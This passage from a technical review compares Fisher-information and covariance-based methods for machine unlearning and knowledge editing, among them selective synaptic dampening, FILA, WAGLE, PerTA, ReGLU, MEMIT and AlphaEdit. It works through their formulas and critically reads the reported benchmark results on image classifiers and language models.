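The ratio also does not reflect how important a weight is in absolute terms. Suppose two weights both have the value 1 and a ratio of 25, but F_D is 0.02 for one and 20 for the other. SSD shrinks both to 4% of their original value. By the quadratic formula, the damage is 0.009 for the first and 9.2 for the second. The approximation is less accurate for changes this large, but the second weight is clearly riskier to shrink.

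Using F_D instead of a score computed only on the retain set saves work because a developer can reuse F_D for later requests. It also limits how large the forget set can be. If the forget set is a fraction f of the training data, and the scores are averages over individual examples, F_D is at least f times F_forget, so the ratio F_forget/F_D cannot exceed 1/f. With α = 10, SSD could not select any weights if the forget set were a tenth of the data.

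This limit may be looser in practice. Foster and colleagues count one backward pass per batch when they estimate the compute required, so they may have squared the gradients of whole batches, the shortcut that van de Ven criticises. Gradients tend to cancel in a batch of mixed classes and to point the same way in a batch of one class, which would raise the ratio.

### Results on image classifiers

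Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet18 and on a Vision Transformer with 85 million weights. They removed whole classes, subclasses (such as rockets from a class of vehicles) and 100 randomly chosen images. The goal was to match a model retrained without the forget set. They also ran a membership inference attack, in which a simple classifier uses the model's outputs to guess whether an image was in the training data. The membership score is the percentage of forgotten images that the classifier labels as training data.

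In the table, each cell gives the percentage for the retrained model and then for SSD.

| Removed data | Network | Retained accuracy | Forgotten accuracy | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket class | ResNet18 | 72.8 / 74.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 2.2 |
| Rocket class | Transformer | 90.1 / 88.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 1.8 |
| Rocket subclass | ResNet18 | 81.5 / 82.4 | 10.7 / 2.2 | 3.9 / 10.8 |
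| Rocket subclass | Transformer | 94.6 / 95.1 | 22.3 / 5.1 | 3.4 / 5.4 |
| Sea subclass | ResNet18 | 81.3 / 81.7 | 91.5 / 75.4 | 52.1 / 21.8 |
| Sea subclass | Transformer | 94.6 / 95.6 | 95.1 / 97.1 | 66.0 / 82.2 |
| 100 random images | ResNet18 | 91.5 / 88.7 | 94.1 / 93.6 | 74.2 / 72.7 |
| 100 random images | Transformer | 98.6 / 98.0 | 98.8 / 98.1 | 91.8 / 85.5 |

SSD nearly matched retraining when it removed the rocket class. Before unlearning, ResNet18 recognised 80.9% of the rockets, and the membership score was 93.4%. The results for subclasses were less consistent. A retrained model still assigns most pictures of the sea to the right broad class, natural scenes, because it has learned from similar pictures. SSD removed too much of this ability from ResNet18, and the transformer's membership score stayed close to its original 88.4%.

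The random-image test provides little evidence about forgetting. The original ResNet18 had a forgotten accuracy of 95.3% and a membership score of 75.8%, so a method that changed nothing would also have come within about 2 points of the retrained model on both measures. Its retained accuracy of 90.7% would have been higher than SSD's.

The gain in speed is clearer. SSD took 120 seconds to remove the rocket class from ResNet18, compared with 1,805 for retraining. Both figures include about 111 seconds for loading and evaluating the model, so SSD itself took about 9. On a similar task, computing F_D accounted for 84% of SSD's own running time, and later requests can skip that step.

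### When the forget set shares its weights

SSD depends on the assumption that some weights matter for the forget set and little else. Foster and colleagues base this on earlier findings that large networks memorise individual examples and that their later layers are highly specialised. The results for the rocket class fit this assumption well, since SSD changed 1.7% of ResNet18's weights and retained accuracy fell by less than 2 points. But showing that the scores had found the right weights would also require a comparison with shrinking an equal number of weights chosen in some other way.

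The assumption worked badly for the "baby" class in CIFAR-100, which also has classes for boys, girls, men and women. With α = 10, SSD removed the class but cut retained accuracy from 76.4% to 44.1%. With α = 20, it removed the class just as completely, but retained accuracy fell only to 73.0%. Shrinking the weights with ratios between 10 and 20 was therefore unnecessary for forgetting the class and caused most of the accuracy loss. A weight can matter over ten times as much to the forget set as to the average training image and still be needed for other classes.

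Shared weights can also make SSD remove more than the influence of the forgotten images. When Foster and colleagues removed babies as a subclass of people, a ResNet18 retrained without the baby pictures still classified 80.0% of them as people, compared with 8.9% after SSD. On the transformer, with a higher threshold of α = 25, SSD closely matched retraining, at 94.1% compared with 93.2%.

In other cases SSD removed too little. The transformer still classified 53.5% of pictures of electrical devices correctly after SSD was used to remove that class, while a retrained model got none right. The membership score was only 1.3%, so an evaluator who relied on it would have concluded that the removal had worked.

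If the scores use recorded labels, the confidence problem that Liu and Chang found in EWC may cause incomplete removal. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the forget set and 0.9 on the rest of the data. All else being equal, the forget scores are about a hundredth of the others, so SSD selects no weights to dampen. The examples a model has memorised best could therefore be the hardest for SSD to remove.

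### Choosing α and λ

Foster and colleagues chose α and λ with an automated search of 50 trials on two of the classes they later reported results for, rockets and a group of vehicles. They then used α between 5 and 50 and λ between 0.1 and 1, which they consider narrow ranges given how different the two networks are. But doubling α changed retained accuracy by 29 points in the baby experiment, so a developer still has to check the settings for each request, which requires some retained data. Foster and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to set both values automatically from the model's losses on the forget set.

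The choice matters more when requests are repeated. SSD has no step that repairs accidental damage, and its designers acknowledge that it can handle only a limited number of requests before retained accuracy starts to fall. *DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) includes a repair step. It selects weights by the ratio of forget-set to retain-set scores, sets them to zero and trains only those weights on the retain set. This lets the retained abilities recover where the two sets share weights, but the developer must keep the retain data and do some training. Shibata (2023) also changes only the weights that Fisher information marks as sensitive to the forget set, but perturbs them instead of shrinking them.

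### Unlearning without stored data or labels

A developer can delete the training data after computing F_D, but must compute it while the data are still available. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) objects that developers may not do this, because their access to a dataset can be temporary or they may not have planned for unlearning when they developed the model.

Labels can also be missing. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024) replaces the Fisher scores in SSD with the gradient of the ℓ2 norm of the model's output vector, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight without using labels. In tests on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, this version was competitive with existing methods. If the output vector consists of logits, the change might also reduce the confidence problem, since the gradient no longer contains the prediction error. Sampling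 labels from the model's predictions would also avoid the need for recorded labels.

### Fisher forgetting in language models

Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, adapt Fisher forgetting to the open language models GPT-Neo and OPT, with up to 2.7 billion weights. They approximate the inverse of the empirical Fisher in blocks of 48 weights, using up to 1,024 gradients from the retained data. This keeps some of the interactions between weights that a diagonal approximation drops. They use this inverse in two methods, Fisher removal and Fisher forgetting. Fisher removal multiplies the gradient ascent step by it, so the weights move less in directions that matter to the retained data. Fisher forgetting omits the gradient ascent step and adds noise, as in the original method.

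Gu and colleagues trained the 125-million-weight GPT-Neo on medical transcripts and then tried to remove 128 of them. The model had memorised 16 of the 128 before unlearning, 4 after Fisher removal, and 8 after either Fisher forgetting or gradient ascent. Gradient ascent took 4 seconds and the Fisher methods about 26 minutes, while retraining took almost 16 hours and left no memorised texts. Some of the texts that stayed memorised after unlearning contained phrases that recur throughout the transcripts, such as descriptions of a patient entering the operating room.

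Fisher forgetting protected other abilities much better than the alternatives, but it often removed very little. Gu and colleagues measured removal by exposure, which falls by 1 when a text's rank among 1,000 comparison texts doubles. They tried to remove 256 passages from the largest GPT-Neo model, then tested it on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell by 59.6 points with gradient ascent, 56.8 with Fisher removal and 2.4 with Fisher forgetting. But exposure fell by 0.06 with Fisher forgetting, compared with 1.24 after retraining.

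The noise may have been too uniform for importance to matter much. Gu and colleagues start their Fisher estimate from the identity matrix, which in effect adds 1 to every weight's score. If we ignore interactions between weights, a weight with a score of 1 gets only 16% less noise than a weight with a score of 0. Typical scores in a language model can be far smaller than 1. For example, a gradient of length 1, spread evenly over 125 million weights, gives each an average score of 0.000000008. Nearly all weights would then receive noise with a standard deviation of about 0.006, whatever their importance. The experiments did not include a baseline that adds equal noise to every weight, so they do not show whether the Fisher information improved Fisher forgetting.

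## Fisher-weighted adapters, masks and task vectors in language models

Selective synaptic dampening shrinks weights according to a ratio of importance scores. In language models, researchers have used similar comparisons of importance on the forget and retain sets to initialize LoRA adapters, decide which weights may change, and rescale weight changes after training.

### Starting an adapter from the weights behind the forget set

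A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W. Normally A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) found that adapters initialized this way often failed to unlearn within 20 epochs. More epochs or a higher learning rate removed the target text but damaged the model's reasoning and its ability to write dialogue.

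Their alternative, FILA, moves part of W into the adapter before training:

1. Compute the empirical diagonal Fisher on the forget set and on the retain set, and divide the first by the second, weight by weight.
2. Add up these ratios along each row of W, and put the square roots of the sums into a diagonal matrix D.
3. Compute the best rank-r approximation of DW, using a singular value decomposition, DW ≈ USVᵀ.
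4. Start the adapter at B* = D⁻¹US^½ and A* = S^½Vᵀ, and replace the frozen matrix W with W − B*A*.

The subtraction in the last step keeps the model's outputs the same at the start. Ideally, each entry of W would have its own importance in the approximation, but there is no exact formula for that solution, and finding it takes a slow iterative search. Cha and colleagues therefore give all the entries in each row of W the same importance.

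Suppose W has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the ratios in its two rows add up to 1 and 4. The best unweighted rank-1 approximation of W keeps the 3. FILA multiplies the rows by √1 and √4, which turns the entries into 3 and 4, so the adapter starts with the 2 from the second row and the 3 stays in the frozen matrix. The first training step can change the second row and the second column but barely affects the 3. Later steps don't have this limit, so FILA influences the update but doesn't restrict it to that row and column.

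Summing the ratios loses most of the detail in the importance scores. In a row of 4,096 weights with a ratio of 1 each, raising one weight's ratio to 4,000 would nearly double the sum. As in selective synaptic dampening, a weight can have a high ratio without mattering much to the forget set in absolute terms.

Cha and colleagues combine FILA with a new unlearning objective, the inverted hinge loss. For each token, the loss is 1 + p(correct token) − p(most likely other token), so training replaces the correct token with the most likely alternative. Unlike the objective used in gradient ascent, this loss has a lower bound.

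They tested both changes by training GPT-Neo to forget 32 passages, stopping when it recalled them no better than text it had never seen. The table gives the results for the version with 2.7 billion weights. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Weights trained | Objective | Adapter start | Epochs | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
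| None (original model) | – | – | – | 52.3 | 10.4 |
| Adapter | Gradient difference | Random | 14.0 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| Adapter | Gradient difference | FILA | 6.8 | 44.8 | 68.7 |
| Adapter | Inverted hinge | Random | 17.8 | 49.6 | 22.2 |
| Adapter | Inverted hinge | FILA | 10.3 | 49.6 | 16.0 |
| All | Inverted hinge | – | 6.6 | 51.8 | 10.7 |

FILA made unlearning faster with both objectives, but it improved retention only with the hinge loss. Cha and colleagues attribute this to FILA also speeding up the divergence that gradient ascent causes. Changing the objective improved retention far more than changing the starting point, and training all the weights with the hinge loss preserved the most. Because the comparison is with a random start, it doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the Fisher scores and how much from starting with large components of W.

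Faster unlearning can go too far. When Cha and colleagues removed a tenth of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, some FILA runs matched the reference model and then moved away from it, so a developer without a reference model would not know when to stop.

### Correcting the Fisher estimate

FILA's scores are averages of squared gradients. Such an average equals the variance of the gradient, which is another way to define the Fisher information, only if the average gradient is zero. The average gradient is zero when the outputs come from the model itself, but generally not for recorded text such as a forget set, where the gradients can share a direction.

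*Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called VILA. The variance of a weight's gradients equals the average squared gradient minus the square of the average gradient. If two examples give gradients of 3 and 1, the average square is 5, but the variance is only 1.

It is less clear whether the variance is the better score for unlearning. If a weight has a gradient of 1 on every forget example, the variance is zero, even though changing that weight would change the loss on all of them. On the retain set, subtracting the mean gradient would likewise hide a weight whose change harms every example. The variance is closer to the statistical definition of Fisher information, but it leaves out first-order effects that matter when training has not converged.

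VILA's clearest advantage over FILA is that it needs less compute. In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the time needed to prepare adapters for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. With a tenth of the authors in the forget set, FILA took 23.3 GPU hours and VILA took 0.8. With 1% of the authors, FILA took 0.71 hours and VILA took 0.09.

In the same study, VILA's advantage over FILA in unlearning depended on the training loss. With gradient difference, average accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions fell to 38.1% for VILA and 50.2% for FILA. With the hinge loss, it was 51.0% for VILA and 48.8% for FILA.

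### Choosing which weights may change

*WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses importance scores to build a mask, which fixes some weights at their original values while training changes the rest. It derives each weight's score from how much the forget loss would change if that weight were scaled slightly and the weights then readjusted to minimize the retain loss again. A weight that still affects the forget loss after this readjustment should be useful for unlearning.

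Calculating the readjustment exactly would require the inverse of the retain loss's Hessian. Jia and colleagues replace the Hessian with a single constant γ for all weights. If fᵢ and rᵢ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for weight θᵢ, the score is

Sᵢ = θᵢfᵢ − rᵢfᵢ/γ.

The first term estimates how the forget loss would respond to shrinking or removing the weight. The second adds the retain set's influence. WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of Sᵢ and trains only the highest-ranked ones, using any unlearning objective plus a retain loss. The best results came from training 80% to 95% of the weights, so the mask protects few of them. On TOFU, computing the mask took about 4 minutes and unlearning took about 30.

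The score probably does not identify the weights most in need of protection. It assumes the same curvature for every weight, so it omits the differences that Fisher scores measure. Jia and colleagues also use an extremely small γ, 0.000001, for TOFU and WMDP. A retain gradient of length 1, spread evenly over 7 billion weights, is about 0.000012 per weight, and dividing this by γ gives 12. Typical weights are a few hundredths, so the second term dominates, and the highest scores go to weights with large gradients on both sets.

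γ is 10,000 for removing the Harry Potter books and 1,000,000 for reducing toxic output, which makes the second term negligible. A large retain gradient doesn't keep a weight out of the mask at either extreme of γ. One possible explanation for WAGLE's results is that the retain loss can repair damage more easily when training can change the weights used for both the forget and retain sets.

Jia and colleagues tested the mask on WMDP by applying gradient difference to Zephyr-7B, an open model. Adding the mask raised MMLU accuracy after unlearning from 44.6% to 55.3%, close to the original model's 58.2%, and lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 34.4% to 31.3%. With NPO, MMLU accuracy rose from 37.5% to 50.3%, although the retain loss had four times the weight in the version without the mask.

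The gains were smaller on TOFU, though WAGLE had better average removal and utility than a randomly chosen mask for all three objectives tested. With NPO, average utility rose from 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.90 before unlearning, while the removal score hardly changed. That score is a weak measure of unlearning, because it is high whenever the model behaves clearly differently on forgotten and retained authors, and it does not compare the model with a retrained one. In one example, the model answered a question about a forgotten author with a string of unreadable characters, whereas a model that had never seen the author would have given a fluent but wrong answer.

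### Rescaling a task vector

A task vector is the weight change that results from fine-tuning a model on some data. To unlearn with one, a developer fine-tunes the original model θ₀ on the forget set alone, giving θ_forget, and subtracts the difference from the model that learned all the data:

θ_new = θ_full − (θ_forget − θ₀).

This takes little time, but the vector also includes changes that other knowledge depends on. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, multiply each entry of the task vector by a number between 0 and 1 before subtracting it. Their method, PerTA, has two versions. With f and r for a weight's gradients on the forget and retain sets, the multipliers are

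- |f| / (|f| + |r|) in the absolute-gradient version,
- f² / (f² + r²) in the Fisher version.

If the retain gradient is three times as large as the forget gradient, the first version subtracts 25% of the entry and the second, the Fisher version, subtracts 10%. If the forget gradient is three times as large, they subtract 75% and 90%. When the gradients are equal, both subtract half. The Fisher version therefore separates weights more sharply, but it also magnifies errors in the estimates.

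As written, the Fisher formula squares the average gradient over each whole set, which is an extreme form of the batch shortcut that van de Ven criticises. It could therefore give too little protection to weights that many retained facts depend on in different ways.

Cai and colleagues tested PerTA on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion weights. The table gives their results for removing a tenth of the authors in TOFU. Forget quality is TOFU's statistical comparison with the reference model, where zero is best. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word given the beginning.

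| Multiplier | Forget quality | Model utility | Extraction, forgotten authors | Extraction, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every weight | −12.5 | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 for every weight | −2.8 | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| Absolute gradient | −1.1 | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| Fisher | −1.7 | 0.548 | 0.077 | 0.295 |
| Reference model | 0 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |

Halving the whole task vector recovered as much utility as the Fisher version and slightly more of the retained text. In this comparison, importance scores improved forgetting at about the same utility but did not add protection. Cai and colleagues report that results with a constant multiplier depend heavily on its value, and that both versions of PerTA still did better than this approach. All the methods lost more than half of the reference model's ability to reproduce retained answers.

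The two versions differ mainly in how they trade forgetting against retention. Averaged over forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the absolute-gradient version had better forget quality (−0.69 compared with −0.87), while the Fisher version had higher retained extraction strength (0.41 compared with 0.38). Both gaps were wider on a model with 3 billion weights, where the absolute-gradient version scored −0.67 for forget quality and 0.56 for retention, and the Fisher version scored −1.21 and 0.61.

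On news articles from MUSE, the full task vector almost destroyed the model's knowledge of the retained articles, with a score of 0.02. The Fisher version scored 0.46, compared with 0.56 for the retrained model. The Fisher version also reduced knowledge of the forgotten articles from 0.64 to 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the retrained model. Removal was less complete when Cai and colleagues used the absolute-gradient version to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from an 8-billion-parameter model. Extraction strength on the forgotten authors was 0.16, about twice the reference model's 0.07.

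PerTA took about 7 minutes to remove a tenth of the authors from the smallest model, while NPO with a retain loss took 23. Computing the importance scores from a fifth of the data saved almost 2 more minutes and gave similar results. PerTA is suited to removing knowledge learned in a recent round of fine-tuning, when the developer still has the earlier model. For knowledge from pretraining, there is usually no similar earlier model that lacks it.

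### Importance in a shared task and in federated unlearning

*Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Kudelya and Shirnin, 2025) describes an entry in a competition on removing synthetic documents, personal details and real training texts from the open model OLMo-7B. The method rescales gradients by importance, dividing each weight's forget gradient by the weight's retain-set Fisher score plus a small constant. A second phase continues unlearning with an optimizer that takes smaller steps where it estimates high curvature.

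Kudelya and Shirnin's best configuration scored 0.483 on MMLU, well above the competition's minimum of 0.371, while gradient ascent scored 0.269. The best configuration also scored 0.28 on the removal and retention tasks, where the competition's NPO baseline scored 0.02. But all three configurations scored zero on the membership inference test, where higher is better. It is unclear how much the importance weighting contributed, because they did not test the two phases separately. The added constant, 0.001 in the best configuration, could also have been larger than most of the Fisher scores, a risk that also applies to Gu and colleagues' experiments.

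Federated unlearning is for data that must stay with separate clients, such as hospitals. Some clients train adapters to forget and others train adapters to retain, and a central server combines them without seeing the data. If the server adds up the updates, the total grows with the number of contributions and can cause damage. *FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the updates, weighting each client's contribution to a parameter by that client's Fisher score for the parameter. The server can then cap the quadratic damage ½ΣFᵢdᵢ² for each retain client, which shrinks the update most at the parameters that client depends on.

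At similar levels of forgetting on WMDP, averaging with Fisher scores left Zephyr-7B with an MMLU accuracy of 48.3%, compared with 45.9% for FULM, an earlier method that adds up the updates. Some of this gain could come from better scaling, so Shah and colleagues also compared FIRM with a plain average whose overall size they had tuned. FIRM was still 2.8 points better at similar forgetting. In two other comparisons, the cap added 0.7 and 1.7 points. On TOFU, FIRM preserved more knowledge of real authors than FULM but had slightly lower MMLU accuracy. FIRM also depends on honest clients, since a client could send the server false Fisher scores.

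### Knowledge that shares the same weights

For each weight, FILA, VILA and PerTA all compare its importance to the forget set with its importance to the retain set. Xiao, Mo and colleagues object that this cannot isolate knowledge in a language model because of superposition, in which a model represents many concepts with overlapping weights. The weights that matter most to the forget set may be just as important to the retain set, or to abilities that the retain set does not cover, in which case the ratio of the two scores gives little guidance.

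They argue that the two kinds of knowledge are easier to separate in a layer's outputs. Suppose a layer has two outputs that rise and fall together by equal amounts on forget text, while on retain text one rises by as much as the other falls. Each output varies equally on both sets, so measuring them one at a time can't distinguish the sets. But their sum varies only on forget text and their difference only on retain text, so an update that acts on the sum would not affect the layer's outputs on retain text.

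Their method, ReGLU, finds such combinations from the averages of hhᵀ over the forget and retain sets, where h is the vector of a layer's outputs. If these averages are C_f and C_r, ReGLU computes

(1 − β)C_f − βC_r

and takes the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which forget outputs are large and retain outputs small, with β setting the balance. If Q holds the eigenvectors as columns, the adapter starts at B = Q and A = QᵀW. It therefore acts only on the part of the layer's output that lies in those directions.

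As with FILA, training could still move the adapter elsewhere. ReGLU discourages this with an additional loss, ‖BᵀP‖², where P holds the main directions of the retain outputs. This loss is zero when the adapter's output has no component in any of these directions.

Xiao, Mo and colleagues compared the methods at settings that kept at least 95% of the original model's utility. The TOFU columns show forget quality averaged over three forget-set sizes. The WMDP column shows Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, where lower is better.

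| Objective | Adapter method | TOFU, Phi-1.5B | TOFU, Llama-2-7B | WMDP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | −10.3 | −11.3 | 54.6 |
| Gradient difference | Ordinary LoRA | −10.3 | −10.1 | 47.7 |
| Gradient difference | FILA | −7.5 | −9.7 | 50.2 |
| Gradient difference | VILA | −9.3 | −10.3 | 38.1 |
| Gradient difference | ReGLU | −7.3 | −8.9 | 35.1 |
| Inverted hinge | Ordinary LoRA | −8.4 | −11.3 | 47.2 |
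| Inverted hinge | FILA | −7.4 | −6.9 | 48.8 |
| Inverted hinge | VILA | −7.8 | −7.2 | 51.0 |
| Inverted hinge | ReGLU | −4.4 | −2.4 | 41.4 |

ReGLU had the best average in every comparison. The importance-based initializations usually helped on TOFU, but on WMDP three of the four removed less hazardous knowledge than ordinary LoRA. This fits the objection, since the WMDP texts probably share much of their language and background knowledge with the encyclopedia articles in the retain set.

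However, the comparison is not a clean test of superposition, because ReGLU has the additional loss and FILA and VILA do not. With its starting point but not the additional loss, ReGLU reached 39.9% on WMDP with gradient difference, slightly worse than VILA's 38.1%. With the hinge loss, it reached 44.0%, still better than both importance-based methods. FILA is also a crude example of importance scoring, because it gives every weight in a row the same importance.

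Preparing ReGLU takes less computation because it needs only layer outputs, not gradients. With a fast approximate decomposition, preparation for Llama-2-7B took about 0.1 GPU hours regardless of the size of the forget set. But the balance β needs tuning, since accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 38.2% with β = 0.1, 30.1% with 0.3 and 36.6% with 0.5. ReGLU also depends on its retain sample as much as importance scores do.

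## MEMIT and AlphaEdit: protecting stored facts through a layer's inputs

ReGLU separates the forget and retain sets through a layer's outputs. Two leading methods for editing facts, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, use the layer's inputs instead. They measure which combinations of inputs the layer uses when the model processes ordinary text, then change the weights mainly along those it rarely uses.

### Facts as keys and values

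Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward layer with two weight matrices. The first matrix, together with a non-linear function, turns the model's hidden state into a long vector k. The second matrix, W, turns k into Wk, which the model adds to its hidden state. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treat W as a memory. The vector k is a key that encodes a subject, such as Michael Jordan, and Wk is a value that encodes a property, such as playing basketball. Their method, MEMIT, inserts facts in four steps:

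1. Choose the layers that matter most for recalling facts, by corrupting the subject's name in a prompt and checking which internal states bring back the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8.
2. Record the key of each new fact, which is the input to W at the last token of the subject's name.
3. Use gradient descent to find a hidden state that makes the model give the new answer.
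4. Update W in one layer after another, so that each contributes a roughly equal share of the change.

The update in step 4 has an exact formula. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys the layer already stores and M₀ their values, and let K and M hold the keys and values of the new facts. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left W as the best least-squares fit to the old facts, so that WK₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. The edited matrix W + ΔW should fit both sets, so it minimises

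‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − M₀‖² + ‖(W + ΔW)K − M‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (W + ΔW)(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + MKᵀ. Subtracting the equation for the old facts leaves ΔW(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = (M − WK)Kᵀ. With C = K₀K₀ᵀ and R = M − WK, the error of the old weights on the new facts, the solution is

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The full set of keys a model stores is unknown, so MEMIT estimates the average of kkᵀ on a sample of text, usually from Wikipedia, and multiplies it by a strength λ, typically 15,000.

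C acts as an importance weight on input directions. If d is one row of ΔW, the squared change in that output over all the preserved keys is dCdᵀ, which is the quadratic damage formula with C in place of the curvature (apart from the factor of ½). For a single new key k with error r, the update becomes

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k),

so MEMIT divides by importance, as a natural-gradient step does. Unlike a diagonal Fisher, C includes the interactions between inputs. It stays small enough to store because every output of the layer shares the same C. For Llama-3.1-8B it has about 206 million entries.

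When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the rephrased ones. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. With ROME, an earlier method that inserts one fact at a time, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

### Replacing the penalty with a projection

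MEMIT's penalty allows some damage to old facts in exchange for a better fit to new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, wanted to remove that trade-off. AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of the key covariance and keeps only those with eigenvalues below 0.01, the directions that preserved keys hardly use. A matrix P projects each update onto these directions. If PK₀ were exactly zero, the edited layer would give the same output as before for every preserved key, however large the update. The full formula is

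ΔW = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the update. A developer computes P only once. Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit is a restrictive special case of their own method, CrispEdit.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, the preserved key is (1, 0), and an edit has to raise the output by 1 for a new key. The projection lets only the second weight change, because changing the first would alter the output for the preserved key. If the new key is (1, 1), raising the second weight by 1 completes the edit. If the new key is (1, 0.1), the second input is only a tenth as large, so the weight has to rise by 10.

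Both edits leave the output for the preserved key unchanged, but they can alter the outputs for other keys. The output for a key of (1, 0.05) missing from the sample would shift by 0.05 after the first edit and by 0.5 after the second. Edits whose keys lie close to protected knowledge therefore need large weight changes, which can damage anything the sample left out. AlphaEdit's penalty on update size limits these changes but leaves the edit incomplete. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared update, the first edit would achieve 99% of the intended change and the second only 50%.

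A projection can also do more damage than MEMIT's weighting if the "unused" direction is used a little. Suppose C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the projection treats the 1 as zero. For the key (1, 0.1), the projected update is still (0, 10), which causes damage of 10² × 1 = 100. Weighting by C while requiring the full edit gives (0.5, 5), which causes half the damage. For the key (1, 1), the two approaches cause almost the same damage.

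### From 2,000 edits to 10,000

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 98.9% and MEMIT's was 65.7%. On GPT-J the difference was much smaller, with 99.8% for AlphaEdit and 98.6% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit also kept LLaMA3's original performance on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits, while performance with the other methods had fallen towards zero by 2,000. AlphaEdit did not fully protect related facts, as specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

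Efficacy here is the share of edits for which the new answer is more probable than the old one. A ruined model that ranks the two at random would score about 50%, so MEMIT's 65.7% is only about 16 points above chance.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, with most of the decline after 5,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also got worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe. GPT-J did not collapse, although its scores on some tests were already low before editing.

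Suresh and Hariharan's efficacy figures are harder to interpret. GPT-J scored 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. Further editing is unlikely to repair a broken model, so the low score at 5,000 may come from a fault in the evaluation, a possibility they leave open.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, explain why the protection runs out. The covariance of real keys usually has no zero eigenvalues, so the preserved keys have some component in every direction. AlphaEdit treats small eigenvalues as zero, so every edit slightly changes the preserved outputs. They found that these changes accumulated over 2,000 edits and often exceeded those under MEMIT, as the example with C suggests. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the projection is computed from a finite sample of keys.

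Their remedy, BetaEdit, puts MEMIT's penalty back inside the projection. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to cover earlier edits as well as the original knowledge. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact with one edit at a time. The measure is stricter than the one Fang and colleagues used, because the new answer must be the model's most probable output, and a ruined model scores zero.

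| Model | Edits | MEMIT (%) | AlphaEdit (%) | BetaEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

On the two newer models, MEMIT outlasted AlphaEdit. Liu and colleagues gave every method of this type a term that protects earlier edits. Fang and colleagues write MEMIT's formula with the same term, but their MEMIT score is so much lower that they may have run a version without it. If so, part of AlphaEdit's original advantage came from protecting past edits rather than from the projection. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit withstands more edits than the other baselines it tested, though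 general abilities still collapse eventually.

Protecting past edits also helps preserve general abilities. Liu and colleagues prove that this protection reduces the total change to the weights when edits do not conflict, because new updates avoid the directions earlier ones used. AlphaEdit only penalizes changes to past edits, which does not always protect them. *EvoEdit* (2025) tracked the first 100 edits in a sequence of 2,000. Accuracy on them fell by 53% under AlphaEdit and by 2% when the projection was updated as edits accumulated.

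This protection depends on edits having distinct keys. When Liu and colleagues took each key from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", 2,000 edits ruined the model even with past edits protected. Keys taken from a word that many prompts share lie close together, so each new edit's key is like the key (1, 0.1) in the example.

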